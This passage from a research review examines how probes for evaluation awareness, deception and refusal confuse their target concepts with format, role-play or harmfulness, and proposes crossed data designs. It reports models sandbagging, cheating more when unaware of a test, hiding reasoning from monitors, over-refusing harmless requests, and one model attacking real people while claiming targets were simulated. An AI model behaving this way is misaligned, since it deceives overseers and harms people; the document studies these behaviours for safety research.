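Devbunova's benchmark evaluations are questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, three standard tests of knowledge, science and arithmetic. The casual deployment prompts are the opening messages of conversations in ShareGPT, a collection of chats that users have shared. Devbunova also built the two missing cells, deployment prompts in benchmark format and casual evaluations. For the first, Devbunova had the language model DeepSeek-V3 rewrite the ShareGPT messages as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems, leaving out those that would not fit. For the second, Devbunova used the opening lines of dialogues in MuTual, a test of reasoning about conversations.

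The ShareGPT messages had a median length of 113 characters, compared with 248 for the benchmark questions, so a probe could have used length to tell them apart. Devbunova divided the benchmark questions into 30 bands by length and drew the same number of ShareGPT messages from each band, which gave 1,076 prompts from each source.

The probes were logistic regressions on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the last token of the prompt. The standard probe was trained only on benchmark evaluations and casual deployment prompts, as in earlier work, while the paired probe was trained on all four cells. The table shows the share of prompts that each probe classified as "evaluation" at layer 24.

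| Prompts | Source | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation, benchmark format | MMLU, ARC, GSM8K | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Evaluation, casual format | MuTual | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Deployment, casual format | ShareGPT | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Deployment, benchmark format | ShareGPT, rewritten | 94.5% | 7.2% |

With equal numbers of the four kinds, the standard probe would be right 51 per cent of the time, about the same as the 50 per cent a pure format detector would score. Switching from casual to benchmark format makes it output "evaluation" 97 percentage points more often on average, while switching from deployment to evaluation adds only 2 points. For the paired probe, the increases are 3 and 96 points. The results at other layers were nearly the same.

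The rewritten prompts are the most convincing part of the study, because they come close to a proper intervention on format. The share of requests labelled "evaluation" rose from 0 to 94.5 per cent when their layout changed. Rewriting them in a formal academic tone without changing the layout left the share at about 0, so tone was not responsible. The answers that DeepSeek-V3 had sometimes filled in by mistake were not responsible either, because the standard probe labelled only 55 to 70 per cent of the multiple-choice rewrites "evaluation" with those answers present, compared with 94–95 per cent after Devbunova removed them.

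There is some doubt about what the 94.5 per cent means. Devbunova counts these verdicts as false positives because the requests came from real users. But Llama receives only the text, and a question with four lettered options and no sign of who is asking looks like a test. If Llama infers from the layout that it is being tested, a probe that detects this inference will give the same verdict as one that detects only the layout. Testing the standard probe on casual messages that openly announce a test would help to distinguish the two probes. The MuTual prompts can't do this, because they are the opening lines of conversations with the test question left out, and may contain no sign of a test. The standard probe's score of 0 per cent on them is therefore weak evidence that it misses evaluations, and Devbunova describes the prompts as an approximation.

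### What the repaired probe may have learned

Crossing the cells broke the link between evaluation and format, but the label still coincides perfectly with the source of the data, because both deployment cells in the table come from ShareGPT and neither evaluation cell does. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) describes the paired design as recovering "a genuine context signal", but the paired probe may be detecting the source instead.

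A probe could therefore score well by learning what ShareGPT users ask about. It could also use a different cue in each format, without detecting any concept of being evaluated. In casual format, it has to distinguish requests for an assistant's help from lines in a conversation between two people. In benchmark format, it has to distinguish questions written by examiners from questions written by DeepSeek-V3, whose phrasing may be recognisable.

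Prompt length may also contribute to the high accuracy, because Devbunova matched it only for the two cells used to train the standard probe. The evaluation prompts tend to be shorter in both formats. The MuTual lines are shorter than the ShareGPT messages, and the benchmark questions are slightly shorter than the rewritten prompts. The difference in the benchmark format is probably too small to produce such high accuracy by itself.

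Devbunova tested the paired probe on a fifth of the prompts, held out from training. This can detect a probe that has memorised individual prompts, but not one that has learned to tell the sources apart, because the training and test prompts come from the same sources. A harder test would use casual evaluations from a source other than MuTual and real requests from a source other than ShareGPT.

The paired probe's results show that Llama's activations contain information that separates the two evaluation cells from the two deployment cells regardless of format, which is more than the standard probe's results show. That information could be about evaluation, source, or both, and these four datasets are not enough to tell which.

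The closest thing to new data in the study is a set of 920 harmful requests from the AdvBench and HarmBench benchmarks. Both probes classified all of them as "deployment". The paired probe therefore had not learned to recognise everything that comes from a test set, or it would have classified these prompts as "evaluation". The result fits better with a probe that treats anything resembling a user's request as deployment. It also fits with a probe that correctly detects visible signs of a test, because a bare harmful request may have none. The result is weak evidence about whether Llama itself would recognise a safety test, since a model can hold information that a particular probe was never trained to find. Devbunova concludes only that such probes should not serve as general safety monitors.

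This result does not necessarily conflict with that of Nguyen and colleagues, whose probe classified most of the deception datasets as tests. The two studies used different models, probes and prompts, and many of the deception prompts were staged scenarios or scripted conversations, unlike the harmful requests. Neither result shows whether models recognise safety tests in general.

Devbunova claims only that the standard method cannot isolate evaluation awareness, not that models lack it. The study also did not measure behaviour.

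### Changing what the model believes

Nguyen and colleagues tried to connect recognition of tests with behaviour. They gave Llama 1,000 multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. It scored 58.6 per cent normally and 15.6 per cent when they instructed it to sandbag. Steering with probe directions recovered less than 5 per cent of the lost accuracy, or about 2 percentage points. Adding a suffix about being deployed to the prompt recovered 83 per cent, or about 36 points. They suggest that Llama does not use these representations of evaluation when it sandbags on such questions. That is plausible, since they had told it to sandbag. The suffix may have worked by overriding that instruction, in which case its effect also has little to do with recognising tests.

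Nguyen and colleagues also steered with features from a sparse autoencoder, the best of which recovered 25 per cent. Features related to test awareness, deception or sandbagging were among the most effective, but so were features for answering multiple-choice questions, so the effect of test awareness was again hard to separate from that of test format. A feature for Japanese emoticons, included as an unrelated control, recovered about 22 per cent. Because this was close to the best result, it is hard to attribute the recovery to evaluation awareness, and Nguyen and colleagues say that the steering may have been targeted noise.

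Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*, trained a model to be sensitive to evaluation. Devbunova reports that they found a direction in its activations whose removal suppressed the evaluation-specific behaviour. Unlike the probing studies, this one shows an effect on behaviour. It establishes that steering can work on a model that is sensitive to evaluation, but not that ordinary models have the same sensitivity. It does not by itself rule out that the direction also represents format, if the evaluations shared a layout, or that the behaviour changed because removing the direction made the activations unnatural.

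In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), Hobbhahn, of the safety organisation Apollo Research, reported that in models nobody had trained in this way, removing evaluation awareness made secret harmful behaviour more frequent and adding it made such behaviour less frequent. This is better evidence than the one-directional effect Anthropic found when it steered Claude Sonnet 4.5, because a general disturbance would be unlikely to push behaviour in opposite directions. It is unclear whether the interventions changed only evaluation awareness. Hobbhahn also describes models that searched for grading scripts and reasoned about what the grader wanted. Removing thoughts of a test may also remove thoughts of a grader, and those could be what affects the behaviour.

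### Telling the model that it is a test

A researcher can add a sentence to the prompt instead of changing the activations. This keeps the task, topic and layout the same, so it rules out, as explanations, most of the concepts that accompany evaluation in benchmark data. Two such experiments in November 2026 gave results that at first seem to disagree.

In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempts models to cheat. The model cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began with "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour". The same line made little difference to the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57 to 53 per cent. peralice calls the findings very tentative because they come from a couple of days' work, but a 27-point drop on the same task is difficult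 to attribute to format.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied agents at OpenAI that encountered warnings, restrictions or obstacles during long tasks. Stating only that the agent was being evaluated did not significantly change how often it made the right decision, but stating what the evaluation was testing had a large effect. Stating the correct objective shifted the success rate in the opposite direction from stating an incorrect one.

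The two results are compatible if the objective matters, because the line that worked on Fable 5.2 both announces a test and describes it as one that "measures agent behaviour", which is close to naming the objective. The line therefore confounds telling the model that it is being tested with telling it that its conduct counts. A line that announced a benchmark of running speed, for example, would help to separate the two. The models and tasks also differed, so the objective may not be the whole explanation.

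Even the OpenAI result has two readings. An agent that already suspects a test learns nothing from being told, so the bare statement could have no effect even if the belief itself has a large one. Telling an agent the correct objective also gives it a hint about what to do, which could improve its decisions even if it thought the task was real.

Hsu and Arnesen also compared evaluations with similar decisions in actual use. All six models did worse in the evaluations, and the gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of the test's purpose. The usual fear is the opposite, that models behave better when tested. This comparison shows only an association, since evaluations and real tasks may differ in difficulty and many other ways. Only the experiment with stated objectives supports a causal claim.

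### Suspicion that models put into words

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they act, and sometimes remark that they may be in a test. These remarks avoid one weakness of probes, which is that a direction in the activations could stand for either evaluation or lettered options. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports on tests of models before their release. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96 per cent of runs of one test. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

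The 96 per cent rate of remarks about being tested is strong evidence that Mythos 5.2 has the concept of a test and applies it without being asked. The rate does not show which properties of the test prompt the remarks, though benchmark-like wording could be one of them. To find out, the institute would have to vary those properties and see whether the remarks become rarer. A high rate is also hard to interpret without the rate in ordinary use, because a model that made such remarks in 96 per cent of real conversations would not be distinguishing tests from ordinary use.

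The figure also doesn't show that suspicion affects behaviour, and a rate this high makes any such effect harder to measure. Only 4 in 100 runs contain no voiced suspicion. If outcomes vary equally in both groups, comparing runs with and without it gives an estimate with about 6.5 times the variance of one from the same number of runs split evenly. The few runs without suspicion are probably unusual in other ways too, which would confound the comparison. As models grow more suspicious, the test data no longer contain comparable runs with and without suspicion, so researchers have to change the model's belief that it is being tested themselves.

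A model that doesn't mention being tested may still suspect that it is. *Evaluation Awareness*, by the policy institute IAPS, cites tests by the UK institute in which Anthropic's Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time but mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3 per cent of interactions. Its predecessor identified evaluations less often, 72 per cent of the time, but mentioned them more often, in 11 per cent of interactions. The December tests suggest one way recognition could rise while mentions fall, because recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, and could solve much harder problems without writing any reasoning down.

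Anthropic has tried to measure unspoken awareness and its influence together. According to cheema, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviews each test transcript, and a judge gives it a score from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readings connect awareness of a test to a specific choice. Mythos 5.2 reached this level in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5. Taken literally, such a score is a causal claim, but the procedure doesn't test it by changing anything in the model. cheema objects that the published results don't include the direction or size of the effect on behaviour. A model that became more honest in these transcripts would raise very different concerns from one that became less honest.

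A model's written reasoning may also be a poor guide to why it acts. During one of the UK institute's cyber evaluations in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, re-created the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. If it believed that answer, a belief that the targets were simulated can't explain those attacks, and its remarks about simulation look more like an excuse than a cause. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model reasons that none of it is real.

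## Deception, harmfulness and refusal

Whether Mythos 5's remarks about simulated targets were an excuse depends on what the model believed when it attacked. Researchers who study deception face this difficulty in every example, because they can't see whether a model intends to mislead the way they can see whether a prompt has lettered options. They have to label deception by things that usually accompany it.

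### What accompanies deception in labelled data

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to give someone a false belief to bring about some outcome. Researchers have found it hard to get a model's ordinary assistant persona to do this, so they usually instruct the model to lie or give it a character with a reason to lie. The deceptive examples then differ from the honest ones in several ways at once: they contain false statements, they obey an instruction, and the model speaks in character. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, add high-stakes vocabulary, villainous personas and negative sentiment to these differences.

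The best-known deception probes come from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025). *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) describes how these probes were trained. The training data for one probe contains true scientific statements, each appearing once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be dishonest. The probe reads the activations on all but the last five tokens of the statement, so that the model could still finish it truthfully or falsely. Only the instruction differs between the two versions, so the label "deceptive" coincides perfectly with the instruction to be dishonest. A second probe is trained on short role-play scenarios in which a character has an incentive to tell the truth or to deceive, and it learns to predict which the model did.

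Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues then tested their probes on scenarios in which a model deceives without being told to, such as one where it hides insider trading. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) reports that probes trained on contrasting instructions reached an AUC of 0.96 to 0.999. This is good evidence that the probes detect more than the wording of the instruction. But the trading scenario also gives the model a character to play and a false statement to make, so the probes could still be detecting either of those rather than deception.

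### Honest text that resembles deception

Gupta and colleagues ran both probes on text that contains features that usually accompany deception but no attempt to mislead anyone. Every example counts as honest, so any example a probe classifies as deceptive is a false positive.

| What the model does | Instruction probe | Role-play probe |
|---|---|---|
| States the opposite of the truth with obvious sarcasm | 87–100% | 87–100% |
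| Plays a game of "wrong answers only" | 87–100% | 87–100% |
| Recites a character's false excuse as an actor in rehearsal | 87–100% | 87–100% |
| Completes a fact as a medieval peasant would | 4% | 96% |
| Completes a fact as an alien visitor would | Under 36% | Under 36% |
| Paraphrases or translates a deceptive line | Under 36% | Under 36% |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the probes respond to role-play, to false information, or to any text related to deception. The translation prompts narrow this down a little. They describe a deceiver and repeat the deceiver's words but seldom set off either probe, so the topic alone is usually not enough. The low rate for the alien prompt is less informative, because in the paper's example the alien correctly names Russia as the largest country. The peasant prompt is the most useful, because it calls for what a farmer would believe, whereas the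 sarcasm and game prompts call for a falsehood. The instruction probe fires on the sarcasm and game prompts but hardly ever on the peasant prompt. That fits a probe that detects a request to say something false, which is what its training data varied.

These tests measure only false alarms, which depend on the threshold the researcher sets. They also use whole responses, although the instruction probe was trained on unfinished statements. Gupta and colleagues limit their conclusion to these particular probes.

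### When the true answer is the disobedient one

Von Klinski and colleagues tested a larger set of published probes on examples that reverse the usual correlations. In one test, the model has to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The correct answer appears in round brackets and a wrong one in square brackets, so only the false answer follows the instruction. Their replication of the instruction probe had an AUC of 0.17 and the role-play probe 0.39, both worse than guessing. One of the other published probes scored 0.96 on this test but 0 on another, and the rest scored below 0.15.

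They also had three language models answer factual questions both as an ordinary assistant and as one of 15 characters who reject the facts, such as a flat-earther. The character's description in the prompt predicts the label perfectly. When they placed both the true and the false answer after the same description, the instruction probe's score fell from 0.86 to 0.44, and the role-play probe's from 0.94 to 0.82.

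To fix this, they trained a new probe on data that included the missing combinations. They added questions where the prompt orders the model to answer wrongly, each with a wrong reply that obeys and a correct reply that disobeys. The new probe scored 1.00 on the bracket test and 0.98 on the characters with a shared description, compared with 0.11 and 0.89 for the most similar earlier probe. The perfect score is unsurprising, since the training data separated truth from obedience. The gain on the characters is better evidence, because the probe's training data included no characters. Another published probe passed every reversed test on Google's Gemma 4 but scored only 0.17 on the characters, which suggests that some accompanying concept has not yet been identified.

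The two studies disagree about what counts as a lie. Gupta and colleagues label the peasant's false statement honest because it comes from the character's ignorance. Von Klinski and colleagues label the false statements of one of their characters, a medieval physician, as lies because they contradict what the ordinary assistant would say. They justify this by the risk to users, who read the same falsehood whatever its cause. A probe that meets one standard will tend to fail the other, and no experiment on probes can decide which standard is right. Von Klinski and colleagues also discard questions that the ordinary assistant gets wrong, so in their data what is true always matches what the assistant believes. A detector of false statements would therefore score as well as a detector of lies.

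### One probe with two names

Jayabahu gives the cleanest demonstration of what happens when two labels coincide completely. In a simple game, a model learns a secret bit, which is 0 or 1, and should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. On conversations with allies, the true bit and the answer the game calls for are the same. A probe trained on those conversations alone is thus equally a probe for either. With rivals the two labels are opposites, so for any such probe

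AUC for the called-for answer = 1 − AUC for the truth.

One version of Gemma 2 learned from rewards to deceive rivals every time. On its conversations with rivals, a probe trained only on conversations with allies had an average AUC for the truth of 0.006. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the truth was still readable, though a researcher who saw only the first result could easily conclude that the model had hidden or lost it. Jayabahu points out that the second probe also had about twice as many examples, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from separating the labels. In two other models, which gave rivals the same answer regardless of the bit, ally-trained probes scored 0.82 and 0.97 for the truth. The ally data couldn't show whether a probe tracked the truth or the model's answer, and the results with rivals differed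 from model to model.

### Why confident examples are lacking

Jayabahu could check every label because the game defines the truth. Smith and colleagues argue that nobody can yet check labels this way for strategic deception, and that the lack of reliable examples is the main obstacle to building a detector.

Misleading behaviour isn't always strategic. A stick insect misleads predators with its body, and a dog may whine at the door to be let out to play because whining has worked before. A poker player, however, bluffs to make an opponent believe something false. To tell the dog from the poker player, a researcher has to change what the audience believes and see whether the behaviour changes with it. A model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice is probably more like the dog.

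The model may also be role-playing. MASK, a benchmark for honesty, includes a prompt in which the model is a secret service agent concealing a security breach from the President. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with a scene that described the agent's posture and gaze, which suggests that it took the prompt for a writing exercise. Smith and colleagues asked several models whether they would be likely to see such prompts in real use. Most models judged most of the MASK prompts much less plausible than prompts from real developers. When asked who would write the MASK prompts, Gemini often guessed an AI safety researcher. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that their questions may have prompted the models' doubt. The insider-trading scenario has the same ambiguity, since the model plays a trading bot with an elaborate background.

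In another case, a user asked a multiple-choice question about a virus, said the right answer would help build a weapon, and demanded a single letter. Gemma 3 often gave a wrong letter, which looks like a lie told to prevent harm, but then immediately explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. Smith and colleagues think the wrong letter was an attempt to refuse while still following the format. A larger model might give only the wrong letter, and that reply alone would not show whether it had the same reason.

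Their last problem is that a prompt can change what a model believes. They told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival company's model, and then found it very hard to make Gemini stop saying so. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have this effect. They infer that the plain statement changed Gemini's belief, in which case its claim to be Qwen was sincere. By contrast, after a MASK prompt, asking the model to stop role-playing almost always brought back its own identity.

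These doubts are a more serious problem for attribution than a missing combination. If the examples labelled "deceptive" contain only acting, obedience and changed beliefs, the concept itself is missing from the data. This criticism applies to claims about strategic deception, but not to the narrower claim of detecting lies told on instruction.

### Five proposed ways round the problem

Smith and colleagues consider five workarounds and find each useful but insufficient. One is to look for statements that the model knows to be false, whether or not it intends to deceive. Such statements are easier to produce, but a researcher must still establish what the model believes and decide whether fiction counts. This approach also misses deception without false statements, such as the evasion, concealment and partial truth that *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) lists among 16 types of deception.

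Another approach is to label an example as deceptive when the model's written reasoning states an intent to deceive. Such statements are usually unambiguous, but every example labelled deceptive then contains talk of deceiving, so a detector of such talk would pass as a detector of deception, as Nanda and colleagues warned. The data would lack examples of deception without any written sign of it, which matter more now that models can do more without writing out their reasoning.

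Researchers could instead train a model to hold a known belief and then lie about it. But the training might produce only a reflex, and checking that the model holds the belief requires the same tests as for any other model. Researchers could also study models doing realistic work, where a model's actions may contradict what it says. In 2025 Smith and colleagues thought it quite possible that no current model deceived strategically in natural settings. Even when the targets are real, as in the Mythos 5 attacks, a researcher still has to find out whether the model believed they were real.

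The remaining workaround is to train detectors on simple lies and hope they also catch strategic ones. Smith and colleagues object that nobody can show this has worked without confirmed examples of strategic lies, though they do not predict that it will fail.

### Dropping some companions of deception

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, tried to improve how well probes generalize between kinds of deception. They trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B's activations in the role-play scenarios, with 172 deceptive and 59 honest responses, then tested the probes on two insider-trading datasets and one sandbagging dataset.

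A probe restricted to the top 100 principal components of the role-play data, but trained on the test scenarios themselves, could separate deceptive from honest responses with an AUC of 0.87 to 0.95. These components therefore contained the information needed to separate the responses, but the role-play probe was relying on the wrong part of it.

To find a better part, they added components one at a time, keeping whichever most improved the score on labelled examples from the test scenarios. The probe's weights still came only from the role-play data. The result is a ceiling rather than a fair test, because the components were chosen using test labels. They also tried a method that needs no test labels, in which they showed a language model the examples at each end of every component. The model described the contrast and rated from 1 to 10 how useful that contrast would be for detecting deception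 elsewhere. No component scored above 6, and they kept the 19 that scored 6 twice.

| Components used | Reporting on insider trading | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| No selection (all activations) | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| 19 chosen from their descriptions | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| About 15 chosen with test labels | 0.93 | 0.83 |

The other insider-trading dataset was uninformative, because the ordinary probe already scored 0.87 on it.

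The method discards concepts that belong only to the training scenarios, but there is little evidence that it isolates deception. Among the components that helped in more than one test, the language model's descriptions were of denying or deflecting versus giving details, minimising versus giving incriminating specifics, and hedged, defensive wording. Its output also included the caveat that truthful people deny things too. In the insider-trading tests, a model that lies typically denies having used the tip, so denial accompanies deception there as well as in the training data. Any concept that accompanies deception in all the datasets will pass this kind of selection. To separate denial from deception, Yoo and Skapars would need honest models that deny false accusations and deceptive ones that volunteer invented details. They also did not alter the components while the model ran, so they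 did not test whether the model uses them to deceive.

### Harmful requests that models refuse

Refusal is easier to label, since anyone can tell from the response whether the model declined. But models mostly refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so the usual data contain few harmless requests that were refused or harmful ones that were answered.

| | Model refuses | Model answers |
|---|---|---|
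| Harmful request | Usual data | Failure of safety training |
| Harmless request | Over-refusal | Usual data |

Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, compute a "refusal direction" in the standard way, by subtracting the average activations on 450 harmless prompts from the average on 450 harmful ones. If harmfulness shifts the activations by *p* and refusal shifts them by *q*, the result is close to *p* + *q*, so "harmfulness direction" would be an equally accurate name. According to Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, researchers have often assumed that the direction represents both harmfulness and refusal.

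Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. Steering along the harmfulness direction made models treat harmless instructions as harmful. Steering along the refusal direction tended to make models refuse without reversing their judgement of whether the request was harmful. These different effects of intervening would be hard to explain if both directions represented the same concept. They also report over-refusal, where a model may judge an instruction harmless and still refuse it.

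*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) uses a different set of four prompt types, combining harmful and harmless requests with the presence or absence of alarming words. For example, asking how to "kill" a computer process is harmless but contains an alarming word. The study gave a small Qwen model 120 prompts of each type and recorded how often it refused.

| | Alarming words | No alarming words |
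|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100% | 100% |
| Harmless | 59% | 8% |

A study with only the top-left and bottom-right cells would find a gap of 92 points but could not separate the effect of harmfulness from that of alarming words. With all four cells, harmfulness raises refusal by about 67 points on average and alarming words by about 26. Harmful requests were already refused 100 per cent of the time without alarming words, so the words could raise refusals only for harmless requests. In a second test without this ceiling, removing the words lowered refusals of harmful requests from 66 to 59 per cent. On harmless requests with alarming words, a probe for harmfulness averaged 0.23, compared with 0.98 on harmful requests. The model therefore often refused requests that the probe scored as harmless, in line with what Zhao and colleagues found.

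### How far over-refusal separates the concepts

In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) compared over-refusals with refusals of harmful requests in Llama-3.1-8B. The over-refusals include refusals to translate or classify a sentence that mentions something dangerous. For each kind of refusal, they took the average activations and subtracted the average on harmless requests that the model answered. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.41.

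In the additive picture, the direction for over-refusal should be *q*, because those requests are harmless, and the direction for harmful requests should be *p* + *q*. If *p* and *q* are perpendicular, a cosine of 0.41 between *q* and *p* + *q* makes *p* about 2.2 times as long as *q*. Most of the usual "refusal direction" would then consist of harmfulness and whatever else distinguishes harmful prompts.

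That remainder could be large. Maskey and colleagues took the two kinds of prompt from different datasets, and a probe could tell them apart perfectly from the first layer of the network, before the model had done much with them. They suspect the probe relied on surface differences in the text. The additive picture may also be too simple, because the direction for over-refusal changed with the task. Over-refused translation requests resembled answered translation requests more than they resembled other over-refusals, a pattern that a single *q* for every refusal would not produce.

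### Harmful requests that models answer

The opposite cell, harmful requests that the model answers, has a less obvious problem. People label these requests harmful, but the model may not represent them as very harmful. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) found that a model's internal readings of harm and of refusal were both lower for the harmful requests it answered than for those it refused. Comparing the two groups therefore holds the human label fixed but lets the model's internal reading of harm vary. Harm and refusal could still be encoded separately, since two concepts can have separate directions and rise and fall together, but the separation is less useful in practice. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) found that detectors of harmfulness were no better than the model's own refusals when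 both raised the same number of false alarms.

*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) holds harmfulness more nearly constant by drawing both refused and answered prompts from one pool of 1,946 harmful or borderline requests. The study generated 25 answers to each request and kept the prompts that the model almost always refused or almost always answered. It also sorted individual pieces of written reasoning by whether the answers that followed were refusals. The same prompt can appear in both groups with different reasoning, so its harmfulness cannot explain the difference.

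Two nearly perpendicular directions can still affect the same behaviour. Zhong and Li found that the direction for a compliant persona was nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction, with cosines of −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen, yet strengthening the persona made both models refuse less often. A researcher who varies only harmfulness and refusal may therefore miss a persona that accompanies one of them.

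### Rare combinations and impossible ones

Most of the combinations missing from these datasets can occur. A model can mislead with true statements, disobey an instruction to lie, or speak like a villain while being honest. It can also tell a lie that happens to be true, if it is mistaken about the facts. Such examples are scarce because researchers have had little reason to collect them. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) found a gap of this kind in data for training safety classifiers. Among responses to harmful prompts, one dataset had no refusals labelled "harmful", and another had 114, or 0.6 per cent of its refusals. A response can decline a request and still contain harmful material, so more data could fill this gap.

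A model can also deceive without an instruction, a role or written reasoning, but this kind of deception is hard to recognise. Researchers might already have examples that they can't label with confidence. Collecting more text won't help until they have a better test of what the model believes and wants.

Strategic deception requires intent by definition, so no dataset can show what it does without intent, just as no dataset can contain a justified over-refusal. A researcher can still study misleading statements with and without intent, since the model trained to mislead Alice may lack intent. Gupta and colleagues suggest defining deception by its results, for example as output that systematically makes an evaluator less accurate. Under that definition, deception without intent is possible and a probe for deception can be tested, but the probe would also have to fire on honest mistakes that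 systematically mislead the evaluator.

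## Data designs that separate concepts

Evaluation and benchmark format are easier to separate than misleading statements and intent, because a person can write prompts that have only one of the two. The most direct way to settle a dispute about their effects is a crossed, or factorial, design, which includes every combination of the concepts, usually in equal numbers.

### Four cells of 250 prompts

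Suppose the researcher in the running example replaces the original prompts with 250 of each kind. The rates of cautious answers below are invented.

| | Benchmark format | Other format |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | 80% | 70% |
| Ordinary use | 28% | 20% |

A concept's main effect is its effect averaged over the values of the other concept. For evaluation this is

½ × (0.80 − 0.28) + ½ × (0.70 − 0.20) = 0.51,

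and for benchmark format it is

½ × (0.80 − 0.70) + ½ × (0.28 − 0.20) = 0.09.

The interaction is the effect of evaluation in benchmark format minus its effect in other formats:

(0.80 − 0.28) − (0.70 − 0.20) = 0.02.

The original prompts showed the same 60-point gap between "both" and "neither", but only ten of them helped to separate the effects of the two concepts. With the new design, the researcher can attribute about 51 points to evaluation and 9 to format, each with a 95 per cent margin of error of about 5 points. Both estimates compare 500 prompts with the other 500, so studying two concepts takes no more prompts than studying one. The interaction is less certain, with a margin of about 11 points, and halving that margin would take four times as many prompts.

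The interaction is still worth reporting because it distinguishes the two rules that have an average effect of ½. It is 1 if caution requires both concepts and −1 if either concept alone is enough.

Balancing the data also makes the estimates less sensitive to labelling errors. If 1 per cent of the evaluation labels are wrong, the estimated effect of evaluation falls only from 51 points to 50. In the original table, errors of that size could shift the whole estimated effect from one concept to the other.

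### Several sources in every cell

A crossed design can replace one confounder with another. Devbunova filled all four cells, but the evaluation and deployment prompts came from different collections, so a probe could have learned to recognise the collections.

Suppose rates of caution vary between sources of the same kind of prompt with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If each cell has a single source, the margin of error on each main effect is about 20 points, and more prompts from the same four sources would barely reduce it. Software that treats the 1,000 prompts as independent would still report a margin of 5 points. With five sources in each cell and 50 prompts from each, the true margin is about 10 points.

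Better still, each source can supply all four cells. A writer could produce four versions of one request, so that the writer's habits and the topic cancel out of the comparison. The researcher must then check that the edits change only what they should. If people write the casual versions and a language model writes the benchmark ones, machine phrasing is confounded with format. For a probe, the researcher can hold each source out of training in turn and test on its prompts.

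### Ten concepts and 1,024 cells

Each additional yes-or-no concept doubles the number of cells, so three concepts give 8 cells and ten give 1,024. At 250 prompts per cell, ten concepts would take 256,000 prompts. The researcher does not need that many, since even one prompt per cell would compare 512 prompts with 512 for every main effect. Writing prompts for all 1,024 combinations is harder, and some of those combinations cannot occur.

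A fractional design uses a chosen subset of the cells. With evaluation, benchmark format and formal tone as the concepts, it could keep four of the eight cells: the three in which one concept occurs alone and the one in which all three occur. Any two of the concepts still appear in all four combinations. But the tone is formal exactly when evaluation and benchmark format are both present or both absent, so the design cannot separate the main effect of tone from the interaction of the other two.

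This can produce a wrong answer. Suppose the model is cautious only when evaluation and benchmark format occur together, and tone has no effect. Among the four cells, the model is cautious only in the one with all three concepts. Each concept, including tone, then gets a main effect of ½. The researcher would discover the mistake by adding the cell with evaluation and format but no formal tone.

Standard fractional designs for ten concepts show how much a researcher must assume in return for fewer cells.

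| Cells | What the researcher can estimate | What the researcher must assume |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | All main effects and interactions | Nothing about interactions |
| 128 | Main effects and interactions between pairs | No interactions among three or more concepts |
| 32 | Main effects, with some pairs' interactions merged | No interactions among three or more concepts |
| 16 | Main effects only | No interactions at all |

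The last assumption is risky for language models, which sometimes misbehave only when particular cues coincide. A sensible compromise is to test a small fraction of the combinations to find the few concepts that seem to matter, and then test every combination of those few.

### Separating concepts in the training data

Crossed test prompts do not show which concept a model learned its response from, so finding that out still requires training on data that separate the concepts. Betley and colleagues (2025) did this in the study that introduced emergent misalignment, and Dubiński and colleagues describe and reuse its datasets. The main dataset pairs ordinary coding requests with insecure code that the user did not ask for. One control pairs the same requests with secure code. In the other, the code is still insecure, but users ask for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security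 course.

| | Ordinary request | Request for insecure code, with a legitimate purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | Broad misalignment | No broad misalignment |
| Secure code | No broad misalignment | No dataset |

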